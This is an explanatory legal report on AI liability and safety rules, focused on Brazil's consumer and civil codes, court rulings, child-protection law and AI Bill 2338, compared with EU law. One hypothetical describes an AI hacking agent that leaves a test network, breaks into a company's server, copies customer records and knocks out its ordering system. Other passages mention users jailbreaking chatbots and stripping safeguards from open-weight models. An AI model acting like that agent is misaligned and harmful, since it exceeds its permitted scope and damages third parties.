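# AI liability and safety rules in Brazil, India, Southeast Asia and Africa

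## Liability, safety rules and the countries covered

Liability law and safety rules are the two main legal tools governments use to control the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Liability law determines who pays after an AI system has harmed someone. Safety rules apply before any harm occurs and may require a company to test a model, assess its risks or report serious incidents to a regulator.

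Most leading AI models come from the United States and China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey, counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, a small number of mostly American and Chinese models underlie healthcare, finance and education services that affect billions of users, and harm may occur far from the country where a company built the system.

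Brazil, India, Vietnam and Kenya host no *frontier developer*, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. These models can do many kinds of task, and other businesses build them into their products. The decisions that make a model safe or unsafe are made abroad, but the four countries have courts, consumer codes and regulators. They must decide what to require of a foreign company whose model their citizens use, and what that company owes when the model causes damage.

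### Paying for harm or preventing it

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) is the standard account of when to use liability and when to use safety rules. It lists four considerations: whether private parties or the state know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm could pay for all of it, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

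For a country without a frontier developer, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour safety rules. The developer knows far more about its model than a ministry in Hanoi or Nairobi does, which favours liability, since a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to use what it knows. The low chance of a lawsuit favours safety rules. A patient in Lagos who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect the illness with the advice, and few patients can afford to sue a company in California. Large developers could pay for an ordinary injury, though perhaps not for a catastrophe. Administrative cost favours liability, because courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator needs trained staff every year.

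Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, sets this out in a formal model of accidents. In the model, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks perfect information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay in full. Neither is necessarily better, and society generally gains from using both.

### From fault to absolute liability

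Liability rules differ in what the victim must prove and in how the defendant can avoid liability. In an invented case that illustrates the differences, a man takes methotrexate for arthritis, which patients should take once a week. He asks the chatbot in a health app how often to take it, and the answer is once a day. He follows this advice and ends up in hospital. A local company runs the app on a model from a frontier developer in California. The local company is a *deployer*, meaning a business or public body that puts someone else's AI model to use.

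Under *fault liability*, the man receives money only if he proves that a company was careless or harmed him on purpose. He might show that the developer never tested the model on questions about medicines, or that it knew the model got such questions wrong and released it anyway. If the developer did what a reasonable company would do, he gets nothing, however bad the injury.

A case in China shows how a careful company can win under this rule. When a Mr Liang asked a chatbot about university admissions, it gave him false information about a campus, then generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information proved wrong. He sued for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in December 2025, as lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons explain in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The company had clearly warned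 users that answers might be inaccurate and had used the accuracy measures common in the industry. The arthritis patient would have a better chance in the same court, which held that healthcare services must meet higher technical requirements and that questions about personal safety call for conspicuous warnings.

Under *presumed fault*, a defendant is still liable only if it was careless, but it has to prove that it wasn't. Lawyers call this a *reversal of the burden of proof*. The injured person must prove that he followed the AI's answer and that it injured him. The developer must then produce its test results and its records of known errors. It still wins if these show that it was careful, but it loses if it kept no records or won't disclose them.

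Under *strict liability*, a defendant pays for harm it caused even if it was careful, unless a listed defence applies. *Product liability*, the liability of makers and sellers for harm from defective products, is often strict. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), tort law adopted the strict rule from the mid-twentieth century because injured people found it so hard to prove a manufacturer's negligence.

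The man still has to prove a defect. Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, and a health app that turns a weekly dose into a daily one seems a clear example. But a maker can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer could argue that nobody yet knows how to find every wrong answer a model might produce, and a court would have to decide whether the defect went unfound because of the limits of science or because the developer chose to do too little testing.

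*Absolute liability* is an Indian rule that requires an enterprise in a hazardous or inherently dangerous industry to compensate people for the harm it causes, even if it took all reasonable care. The Supreme Court of India set out the rule in *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986), after gas escaped from a factory in Delhi in 1985. The older English rule of strict liability, from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, excused a defendant when the harm came from an act of God, an act of a stranger or the victim's own fault, but the Indian rule has no such exceptions. The arthritis patient would need to prove only his injury and its cause if an Indian court counted running a chatbot as a hazardous activity, though that is very different from running a gas plant.

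### Why AI strains these rules

The man in hospital has little evidence beyond the wrong answer on his phone. To prove carelessness, he must link that answer to a decision someone made while building a model with billions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. According to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), a paper on accountability in machine learning, this takes at least the money and expertise to examine the model from outside, and ideally access to the company's own systems. Companies rarely give that access. Stanford HAI found that developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the training data for several of their largest systems.

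Strict liability only partly solves this, because the claimant must still prove the defect and the causal link. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), a paper on AI harm across borders, therefore treats opacity as a problem for both strict and fault rules. The European Directive makes proof easier for the claimant. Once a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, and the court presumes a defect if the company fails to do so. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

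Responsibility is also hard to divide. The developer trained the model, but the deployer wrote the instructions that shape its replies in the app and may have removed a warning. Another firm may have supplied the medicines database. Indian product liability law assumes that each company's part can be distinguished, as the *AI and Consumer Rights in India Working Paper* (2026) points out, but in this chain it often cannot.

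Liability is also hard to assign because, under product law, it tends to depend on whether the defect existed when the product left the factory, whereas the developer and deployer can both keep changing a chatbot for as long as it runs. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes that liability should shift toward whoever makes the change, so that a deployer or user that removes a model's safeguards takes on more of it and the developer keeps less. Under the European Directive, the developer is liable for defects in software that remains within its control, including defects that come from an update or from the lack of one. An injured person can claim the full sum from any of the liable companies, which then divide it among themselves.

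When the maker is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable. Countries without a frontier developer have an interest in this rule because it gives victims a defendant they can sue in a local court. The rule is an imperfect fit for a health app with a local operator, and a worse one for a chatbot that people open in a browser, which may have no importer at all.

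Whether the man can use strict liability may depend on whether the law classes the chatbot as a product or a service. Product law developed around physical objects. The Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service because it lacks standardised, stable and inspectable measures of quality, and added that strict liability would burden providers and hinder innovation. The point about quality is odd, because users need more protection if nobody can inspect a chatbot's quality. The European Directive defines software as a product, even when it is supplied free of charge, and exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. But the Directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes.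 A person whose reputation suffers from a false answer must therefore rely on another law.

A user can also harm somebody else. For example, a user might trick the same chatbot past its safeguards (a jailbreak), obtain a dangerous dose and give it to a relative. The developer can argue that the user's deliberate act broke the chain of causation, a defence that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes in a discussion of negligence. Under the European Directive, a third party's act does not reduce the maker's liability if the product was also defective, so the question becomes whether weak safeguards are a defect. That seems the better question for a court, because developers know that users attempt jailbreaks and test for them.

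*Open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, make the question harder. Users can remove the safeguards on their own computers, and the developer cannot detect or stop this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the limits on safeguarding such models as fundamental.

### Europe as the comparison, and the countries covered

The European Union is the usual comparison because it has legislated with both tools. Its AI Act contains the safety rules and, as the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices as an unacceptable risk, among them social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications or judging creditworthiness, are lawful under strict conditions. Limited-risk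 systems mainly carry duties of transparency, and systems with minimal or no risk carry almost none. General-purpose models have duties of their own, which a voluntary code of practice helps developers to meet. The Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

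In Soares (2026), *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, Brando Benifei, one of the AI Act's lead negotiators, objects that a fine under the Act punishes the company but leaves the victim with nothing. Compensation falls under the Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped victims in fault cases through lighter requirements of proof, court-ordered evidence and, under certain conditions, a presumption of causation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025 because national governments could not agree. Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that a year later Socialist and Green members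 of the European Parliament asked for the proposal to be revived, and the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. A European whose injury falls outside the Product Liability Directive therefore still depends largely on national law, with no EU rule that makes fault easier to prove.

*Global South* here means the countries of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia whose people use frontier models trained by companies elsewhere. The term usually refers to low- and middle-income countries in these regions, but it is imprecise about both geography and income. India and Vietnam lie north of the equator, and Singapore, a member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), is one of the richest places in the world. China often places itself in the group, but for AI law it belongs with the United States because it hosts frontier developers.

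These countries use very different instruments. Vietnam has a binding AI law. Brazil has an AI bill, along with consumer and civil codes that predate chatbots, and India combines official guidelines with its older law on products and hazardous industry. ASEAN has issued *voluntary frameworks*, official guidance that carries no penalty, and the African Union has a continental strategy. In Nigeria and Kenya, regulators and private claimants have used existing law against Meta, the American company that owns Facebook. In 2026 authorities in Asia and Brazil issued orders against Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

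## Brazil's consumer and civil codes

Brazil's general law already makes companies pay for much of the harm that AI causes, even if they were careful. The Consumer Defence Code of 1990 imposes strict liability on companies that supply products and services to consumers. The Civil Code of 2002 does the same for activities that are risky by nature, whoever the victim is. Brazil's AI bill refers liability claims to both codes.

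### Strict liability for products and services

Article 2 of the Consumer Defence Code (Presidência da República, *Lei nº 8.078, de 11 de setembro de 1990*, 1990) defines a consumer as any person or company that acquires or uses a product or service as its final user. A clinic that pays for a chatbot to draft its own letters can qualify. A software firm that buys access to a model to build an app usually can't, because it passes the service on to others. The Superior Court of Justice, which has the final say on interpreting federal statutes, sometimes still treats such a business as a consumer if it is in an especially weak position.

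Article 12 makes the manufacturer of a product, "national or foreign", and its importer strictly liable for harm from defects, including bad design and insufficient information about risks. As in Europe, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect, given how the company presented it, its reasonably foreseeable uses and risks, and when the company released it. A better product on the market does not make an older one defective.

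Article 14 applies nearly the same rule to services. A Brazilian claimant can therefore rely on strict liability whether a court classes a chatbot as a product or a service. Mr Liang could not do so in Hangzhou because the court classed the chatbot as a service. Under Article 14, self-employed professionals are liable only for fault. If a self-employed doctor passes on a chatbot's wrong answer, the patient must prove that the doctor was careless, but need not prove that the chatbot's supplier was.

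Article 3 limits the Code to services supplied for remuneration, and many people use chatbots without paying. Brazilian courts, however, read "remuneration" broadly. In 2012 the Superior Court of Justice rejected the television presenter Xuxa Meneghel's suit to make Google remove certain search results, but held that free search was still a consumer service because remuneration includes indirect gain. A company that offers a free chatbot also gains indirectly, from advertising, users' data or later subscriptions. India's consumer statute, by contrast, excludes services rendered free of charge.

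Article 17 extends strict liability to bystanders by treating every victim of a defective product or service as a consumer. The Superior Court of Justice applied it to people whose house was hit by a falling aircraft carrying bank mail. They had no contract with the airline, but it was supplying a service to someone else. By the same reasoning, a person who takes a wrong dose on the advice of a relative's chatbot has a claim against the chatbot's supplier. A person about whom a chatbot invents a criminal record arguably has one too. The Code covers moral damage, meaning distress and injury to a person's dignity or reputation, which the European Product Liability Directive mostly leaves out.

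Articles 7 and 25 make everyone who contributed to the harm jointly liable, as the European Directive does. Under Article 25, the maker of a component that causes harm is liable together with the company that built it into the finished product or service. This fits a health app that runs on someone else's model. Where the model writes the text that injures the patient, its developer has only a weak argument that it sells access to a general-purpose tool and not a component.

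Article 10 of the Code also requires a supplier that discovers a danger after release to immediately tell the authorities and warn consumers. Brazilians know the rule from car recalls, but its wording does not exclude software. A developer that learns its model gives fatal dosing advice would have to report this in Brazil, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

### Evidence, contracts and collective actions

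A consumer must prove the harm and its link to the product or service. Articles 12 and 14 then automatically require the supplier to prove that there was no defect. Article 6, item VIII, also lets the judge shift the burden of proof on other points if the consumer's account is plausible or the consumer is in a weak position to prove it. An AI user will often be in that position because the company holds the conversation logs and test results. A judge could, for example, require the company to prove that its chatbot did not give the answer the user remembers.

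Article 51 of the consumer code voids contract clauses that exclude or reduce a supplier's liability to individual consumers, or that force them into arbitration. A clause in a chatbot's terms of service capping damages at 100 dollars would therefore have no effect against an individual user in Brazil. If the consumer is a company, the parties may limit compensation in justifiable situations, so a large business customer may be bound by a cap it agreed to.

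Article 101 of the Consumer Defense Code lets consumers sue where they live, and the Code of Civil Procedure gives Brazilian courts jurisdiction over consumer disputes when the consumer lives in Brazil, even if the supplier is based abroad. The judgment can still be hard to enforce against a company with no assets in Brazil.

Few people would sue over a small loss, which is one of Shavell's reasons for preferring regulation. The Code partly addresses this problem by allowing collective actions. Under Article 82, public prosecutors, governments, public consumer agencies and consumer associations that are at least a year old can sue on behalf of a group. The court can rule on the company's liability in general terms, after which each victim has to prove only their own loss. If too few victims come forward within a year, the bodies entitled to sue can collect damages for a public fund, so the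 company does not benefit from victims' failure to claim. Prosecutors and associations already use such actions against foreign technology companies. In July 2024, federal prosecutors and Idec, a consumer association, sued WhatsApp for about 1.7 billion reais over its privacy policy.

### The supplier's defences

A supplier is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market, that there was no defect, or that the harm was exclusively the fault of the consumer or a third party. So if a user ignored an obvious warning but the chatbot was also defective, the supplier is still liable, though a court may reduce the damages.

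Third-party fault is the defence most likely to matter for AI, because people misuse models on purpose. In Brazilian courts, the defence fails if the third party's act is an ordinary risk of the business. Under a 2012 precedent of the Superior Court of Justice, banks are strictly liable for third-party fraud in banking operations, because such fraud is a risk of running a bank. But in 2019 the court held that a snack bar was not liable for an armed robbery in its free, open car park, because it treated the robbery as outside the risks of the business.

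Jailbreaks seem closer to bank fraud than to the robbery, because developers expect them and build the safeguards that fail. A developer would therefore struggle to blame the user alone. It would have a better case if the user had removed the safeguards from an open-weight model, though a claimant could still argue that this was predictable when the developer released the weights. Brazil seems to have no settled rule on such modified models, and the bank cases do not decide the question because they concern systems that the bank itself controls.

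Brazilian law is also stricter than the European Directive about risks that nobody knew of at launch. In May 2020 the Third Panel of the Superior Court of Justice decided the Sifrol case, Recurso Especial 1.774.372. A woman with Parkinson's disease had taken Sifrol, which left her with a compulsion to gamble, and she lost much of her property. The leaflet did not mention gambling at the time. The court held that a risk nobody could have known at launch is still a defect present from the product's conception, and that the maker must bear it as part of its business. Lawyers call such risks "development risks", a term used in the title of a commentary on the ruling, *“Caso SIFROL” e riscos do desenvolvimento* (2021).

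Courts treat known risks differently if the manufacturer disclosed them. In *Recurso Especial nº 1.402.929* (2023), a patient had developed a severe syndrome after taking dipyrone, a painkiller sold without prescription. A lower court ordered the manufacturer, Sanofi, to pay because the risk was part of its business. The Superior Court of Justice (Superior Tribunal de Justiça) reversed this, although the medicine had caused the illness. It reasoned that every medicine carries some risk, and that an adverse reaction is not a defect if the leaflet describes the reaction and how often it occurs. Cortiano's *Medicamentos* analyses a case in which a state court in Paraná ordered a laboratory to pay for a reaction missing from the leaflet.

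The medicine cases make vague warnings risky for AI developers. "This chatbot can make mistakes" is closer to a leaflet that warns of unspecified side effects than to the dipyrone leaflet. A developer would have a much better argument if it published its model's error rate on questions about doses and showed it to users who asked such questions. That argument may still be weaker than a drug maker's, because people expect medicines to have side effects but may not expect a health app to invent a dose.

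The Sifrol ruling comes from one panel, and other courts could depart from it. Article 12 makes the release date relevant to whether a product is defective, so defendants can argue from the text that they should be liable only for risks that were knowable then. Fragoso (2025) opposes a general rule excusing makers for development risks but would allow exceptions. Frontier models would be an obvious candidate for an exception because their developers cannot list everything a model might do, but the developers know this at release, which is a strong reason not to excuse them.

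### Victims who are not consumers

The Civil Code's ordinary rule is fault liability. Article 927 adds strict liability for anyone whose normal activity, by its nature, creates a risk to the rights of others. It does not list these activities, so judges decide case by case. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that employers can be strictly liable under the article for accidents at work. The case involved a guard on armoured vans that moved cash, which is dangerous work however careful the company is.

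Whether training or running a powerful model is risky by nature remains open. A chatbot that helps people write letters seems no riskier than a word processor. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own over many steps, is more likely to count as risky if it can run commands on other people's computers. Article 931 also makes companies strictly liable for harm from products they put into circulation, even if the victim is not a consumer. A business that cannot use the Consumer Defence Code could therefore rely on Article 931 against the maker of a defective model, if a court accepts that software is a product under the Civil Code too.

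### The São Paulo voice case

On 31 October 2024, the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo applied the ordinary rules to a dispute over generative AI in *Apelação Cível nº 1119021-41.2023.8.26.0100* (2024), an appeal ruling. A professional announcer claimed that a shopping centre's retailers' association had used his voice in a YouTube advertisement without permission, and he submitted a notary's record of how similar the voices were. The association replied that its contractor had generated the voice, called "Antônio", with Microsoft Azure. It also called the suit reckless because the announcer had brought similar claims over advertisements for Uber and several banks.

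The first judge dismissed the claim, reasoning that a synthetic voice could not be the announcer's. The appeal court unanimously annulled the ruling. It reasoned that generative AI draws on existing data, so a synthetic voice can still infringe a real person's rights. It also found that the many lawsuits proved only that the software kept producing a voice like his, and did not rule out that the voice was his. The court ordered expert evidence comparing the two voices, after which the parties could argue about who had made the advertisement and whether anyone had checked the voice first.

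The court awarded the announcer nothing. Its headnote refers to the liability of the user of AI software "as well as the developer", but Microsoft was not a party, so the court did not rule on developers' liability. The court also relied on a duty of care, which is closer to fault than to strict liability. Some of its technical support is weak, such as a plagiarism-detection company's estimate that about 60 per cent of GPT-3.5's output contained copied text, which has little bearing on a synthetic voice. But the practical holding is sound. The fact that AI made something is not a defence, and a company that uses a generated voice may have to show what it checked.

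### Platforms and the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's 2014 framework law for the internet, contained a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects an online service from liability for users' content under set conditions. Under article 19, a platform was liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a specific court order to remove it. According to *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, an entry in WILMap, Stanford's database of laws on platform liability, this protected platforms more than most notice-and-takedown systems do.

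On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court held, by eight votes to three, that the article was partly unconstitutional. According to the court's own summary, STF's *Responsabilidade de plataformas digitais por conteúdo de terceiros*, one of the two cases began with a fake Facebook profile that Facebook left online after a complaint. The other involved a community on Orkut, a former social network, whose members mocked a teacher as ugly and unbearable. The court replaced the general need for a court order with several rules:

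| Type of content | When the platform is liable |
|---|---|
| Crimes and unlawful acts in general | It fails to remove the content after a private notice |
| Offences against a person's honour | It disobeys a court order |
| Paid advertisements and artificial distribution networks | Even without notice, unless it proves that it acted diligently and in reasonable time |
| Listed grave crimes, such as terrorism, incitement to suicide and sexual crimes against children | It fails systemically to prevent or remove such content |

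The court revised the text on 17 June 2026, this time unanimously, and made it final at once (Coutinho, 2026, *STF dá 60 dias para plataformas se adequarem às novas regras*). A platform that does not act on a notice is now jointly liable with the author of the post, unless it reviewed the content diligently and had reasonable doubt that it was unlawful. The "presumption of liability" for advertisements became a rebuttable presumption of fault. The 2025 text had also mentioned "chatbots or robots" as a means of artificial distribution, referring to accounts that spread posts and not to assistants such as ChatGPT. The court dropped those words so that nobody would read them as making automated technology unlawful in itself, according to Trench Rossi Watanabe's *Brazilian Supreme Court refines its decision on application providers’ liability* (2026).

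The Supreme Court's ruling covers content generated by third parties and expressly excludes strict liability. A developer could therefore argue that the user's prompt makes a chatbot's answer third-party content, so that the developer is liable only if at fault. This argument should fail in most cases, because the user supplies a question and the model composes the answer. It is stronger when a user dictates a defamatory text and the model merely polishes it. If the user then posts the result on a social network, the network falls under the Supreme Court's rules and the developer under the consumer and civil codes.

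The ruling's local office requirement may matter more to AI companies than its liability rules. The consolidated text, *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, requires internet application providers operating in Brazil to keep an office there, with a corporate representative that has full powers to answer in court, supply information and pay fines. The Marco Civil defines an internet application broadly, as functions people access through a connected device, which seems to include a chatbot. If so, a victim suing a chatbot provider would have a local address for the lawsuit.

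### The law protecting children online

Law 15.211 of 2025, known as the ECA Digital, is a safety law that applies much more clearly to chatbots. It covers IT products and services aimed at minors or likely to be accessed by them, wherever the company is based (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 15.211, de 17 de setembro de 2025*, 2025). It has applied since 17 March 2026, and a summary by Instituto Alana (2026), a children's rights organisation, lists AI chatbots among the services it covers. Providers must manage risks to children's health and safety before harm occurs. Fines can reach 10 per cent of the group's revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per violation, and penalties also include suspension of the service.

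The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880* (2026) makes the data protection agency, the ANPD, responsible for enforcement. Data Privacy Brasil's *Análise dos atos normativos de implementação do ECA Digital* (2026) explains that the decree also treats AI systems that allow sexually explicit interaction as pornographic content. Providers must hide or blur such content by default until they have verified the user's age, and a self-declared age is not enough. Apps that describe themselves as adults-only must also comply, according to an ANPD guide covered in Mozelli's *Nem apps para adultos escapam* (2026).

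In September 2026 the government targeted 13 "AI boyfriend" apps, including Character.AI and Replika. *Governo mira 13 apps de 'namorados de IA' por riscos a menores* (Franco, 2026) reports that an official analysis found faulty age checks, sexualised content and data collection problems. The law also helps private claimants indirectly. Under article 14 of the consumer code, a service is defective if it lacks the safety a consumer may expect, and a chatbot without the protections the law requires for a 13-year-old hardly offers the safety a parent may expect. But the law does not require developers to test whether their models can, for example, help someone build a weapon.

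### A wrong medicine dose

Suppose the arthritis patient who took methotrexate daily instead of weekly lives in Recife. He is a consumer, the health app is a service, and article 14 applies even if the app was free. He can sue the app's operator, the Californian developer or both in his own city. If he dies, his family can bring the claim. He has five years to sue from when he learns of the harm and who caused it.

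He has to prove that he followed the app's answer and that the daily dose injured him. A screenshot and his hospital records would be strong evidence. If he has no screenshot, the judge can use article 6 to make the operator produce the conversation log, and can accept his account if the operator has deleted it. He does not have to explain how the model produced the answer. The companies must prove that the service was not defective, which is hard after an error like this one.

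The developer would probably argue that the operator removed a warning or wrote bad instructions, and that the patient ignored his prescription. The operator's mistake does not help the developer against the patient, because the developer and operator belong to the same supply chain, though the developer can later recover money from the operator. The developer might have a stronger defence if the operator had broken an express ban on medical use, since it could then argue that it never offered its model for this purpose. A court would probably ask whether the developer enforced the ban.

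The patient's own conduct is the stronger defence. His doctor wrote "once a week", the box carried the same instruction, and he trusted an app instead. But people use health apps because they are unsure about such instructions, so a court is unlikely to find him solely at fault. It would probably hold both companies jointly liable for his medical costs, lost earnings and moral damage, perhaps reducing the award because he ignored the box. Under the Sifrol ruling, the companies could not escape liability by arguing that this particular error was unforeseeable.

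### An AI agent that breaks into a company's system

Suppose a developer in the United States is testing how well its new agent can hack. The test network should be isolated, but someone has connected it to the internet by mistake. The agent breaks into the server of a distribution company in Curitiba, copies customer records and takes the ordering system offline for three days. The distribution company loses 400,000 reais.

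The Consumer Defence Code probably does not apply. The distribution company is a victim, but article 17 protects victims of a product or service that someone supplied. The airline, for example, was supplying transport when its aircraft crashed. In a test, the developer supplies nothing, and it can prove that it had not put the agent on the market. If the agent were already on sale and had strayed into the server while working for a customer, the company could claim as a bystander under article 17, with strict liability.

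In the test case, the company would plead strict liability under article 927 of the Civil Code. It would argue that a developer creates a risk for everyone with a computer when it trains software to break into computers and then tests whether it can. The developer would answer that security testing reduces risk, and that its isolated network made the activity safe until an employee made a mistake. The company has the better argument, because an activity that is harmless only while the isolation holds is dangerous by nature. But no established line of cases on AI testing supports either side, so a careful lawyer would also plead fault.

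The company must prove the intrusion, its loss and the developer's fault. Fault should not be difficult to prove, because connecting a hacking test to the internet is careless by almost any standard. The company's server logs would show the intrusion but might not identify the developer. If the company can make a plausible case that the agent was responsible, the Code of Civil Procedure allows the judge to shift the burden of proof to the developer, which has the test records and is therefore better able to produce the evidence.

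The developer might blame the contractor who set up the network, but a company is liable for those who act on its behalf. It might also point out that the distribution company had left an old flaw unpatched. That does not excuse the break-in, but the Civil Code lets a judge reduce compensation if the victim's own fault contributed to the loss. Customers whose records the agent copied would also have claims, but probably small ones, because the Superior Court of Justice held in 2023 that a leak of ordinary personal data does not by itself prove moral damage.

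## Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has no general AI law yet. Bill 2338 of 2023, which the Senate passed on 10 December 2024, would add safety rules for AI systems and leave the consumer and civil codes to govern most claims for damage. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still considering it in November 2026 and does not appear to have voted by 5 December.

### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

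In September 2021 the Chamber of Deputies passed an earlier AI bill, a short text that consisted mostly of principles and made fault the default basis of liability. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, wanted a fuller law and in 2022 appointed a commission of 18 jurists to write it. That December they delivered a draft and a report of more than 900 pages, and Pacheco introduced the draft as Bill 2338 in May 2023. Like the European AI Act, the bill sorted AI systems by risk, but it also had a chapter on liability, which the European Act lacks.

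A temporary Senate committee then rewrote the draft. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, produced several versions during 2024 while senators filed almost 200 amendments. *Complementação de Voto*, his report of 3 December 2024, explains two concessions to critics. Companies would no longer have to assess a system's risk level before launch, though doing so would count as good practice. Gomes also removed internet applications, such as systems that recommend posts on social networks, from the high-risk list because he found the entry too vague and wanted to protect freedom of expression.

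The committee approved the text on 5 December. Brasil de Fato reported that the government and the opposition had made a deal after a dispute over passages on disinformation, and that Gomes withdrew some of the text to allow a symbolic vote, in which senators do not register individual votes. The committee also accepted an amendment that leaves the regulation of online content to separate legislation. The Senate passed the bill five days later. The official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, lists four senators against, though some press accounts call the vote unanimous. The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025.

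Some English translations of the bill still use the May 2023 text. The liability chapter in that text is quite different from the one the Senate passed, so a reader who relies on it will get the bill's rules on damages wrong.

### Banned and high-risk uses

Article 13 bans AI systems built to push people into behaviour that harms their own or others' health or safety, to predict who will commit a crime from personality or past conduct, or to help produce sexual abuse material involving children. Public bodies may not score citizens in an illegitimate or disproportionate way to decide who gets services. The article also bans real-time biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition, but its exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people, suspects caught in the act and fugitives cover much of what police would want the technology for.

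The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, but Article 1 exempts systems developed and used solely for national defence. The ban would therefore apply to the police and private security firms but hardly affect the armed forces.

The last sentence of Article 13, the important one for frontier developers, requires developers to take measures to curb the use of their systems for banned purposes. A company whose image model can generate child abuse material would have to build safeguards against it, even if the company never intended that use. The bill does not set a standard for how well the safeguards must work.

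Article 14 lists twelve groups of high-risk uses. They include safety devices in water and electricity networks, selecting students, hiring and dismissing workers, deciding who gets essential services, self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and border control. The list omits credit scoring, which the European Act includes, although a regulator might treat credit as an essential service. Regulators can add uses under Article 15, after consulting the public and studying the effects of the change.

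The bill classifies systems as high-risk based on their use, so the same general-purpose model can be part of a high-risk system at a hospital and an ordinary one at a florist. Companies that develop or use a high-risk system must test it, keep records and act against discriminatory results. People affected by such a system can ask for an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it.

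High-risk systems also need an *algorithmic impact assessment*, a study of their effects on fundamental rights and the measures that reduce the harm. The company carries it out before launch, updates it while the system is in use and publishes the conclusions, except for trade secrets. The developer must share the assessment with its sector's regulator. A company that discovers an unexpected risk after launch must immediately tell the regulator and the other companies in the supply chain.

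The high-risk list covers health applications that "assist diagnoses and medical procedures" where there is a relevant risk to people's physical or mental integrity. A hospital's diagnostic tool clearly qualifies. The operator of the arthritis patient's app could argue that answering questions about doses assists neither diagnoses nor medical procedures, so the operator owes no impact assessment, even though an assessment might have caught the methotrexate error. A regulator could settle the question by listing such apps as high-risk.

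### Duties on general-purpose and generative models

Article 29 requires the developer of a general-purpose and generative system to assess the system's risks, including any *systemic risk*. This is an exception to the rule that risk classification is voluntary. Gomes rejected amendments that would have limited the chapter's duties to systems already classed as high-risk.

If the system has systemic risk, Article 30 adds duties that the developer must meet before commercial release. The developer must describe the model and document its tests and the risks it could not remove. It must also use lawfully collected data, publish a summary of the training data, limit energy use and give other companies understandable instructions. Article 31 goes further by requiring developers of any generative system to identify and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment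 and freedom of expression, and to show regulators the evidence if they ask for it in a formal proceeding.

Much of this is paperwork, but it would matter in court. A developer can comply with Article 30 by documenting that its model has a serious risk it cannot remove, and the article does not forbid the release. If the developer did not warn users about that risk, a claimant could use the document against it. Sanofi won the dipyrone case because its leaflet had warned patients about the risk.

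Under Article 32, developers that sell access to a model through an interface must cooperate with the companies that build products on it, "to the extent of their participation", for as long as the service runs. In the health app case, the Californian developer could not ignore the operator's questions about medical errors.

Article 30 applies even if the developer releases the model under a free or open-source licence. That seems to cover open-weight models, but the duties arise only before release "for commercial purposes", so a developer could argue that a free download is not commercial. Regulators may also create lighter rules for open and free standards and formats outside the high-risk category. Article 18 treats a business that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, as the system's developer. Someone who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model for a product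 would therefore take on a developer's duties, which is sensible, although such people are often hard to find.

### Systemic risk as harm to fundamental rights

Article 4 defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative AI system "with significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights". The European definition is based on the model's capabilities and covers effects on public health, public security and society as a whole, as well as fundamental rights. The European Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Brazil's bill sets no such threshold, so the text alone does not establish which models qualify.

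A chatbot that helps someone release a deadly pathogen would still fall within the Brazilian definition, because Brazil's Constitution protects life and security, and mass death has a significant impact on both. But the definition gives developers little idea what to look for beforehand. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the European Act names four risks to test for: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Brazilian bill does not name any of these as risks to test general-purpose models for.

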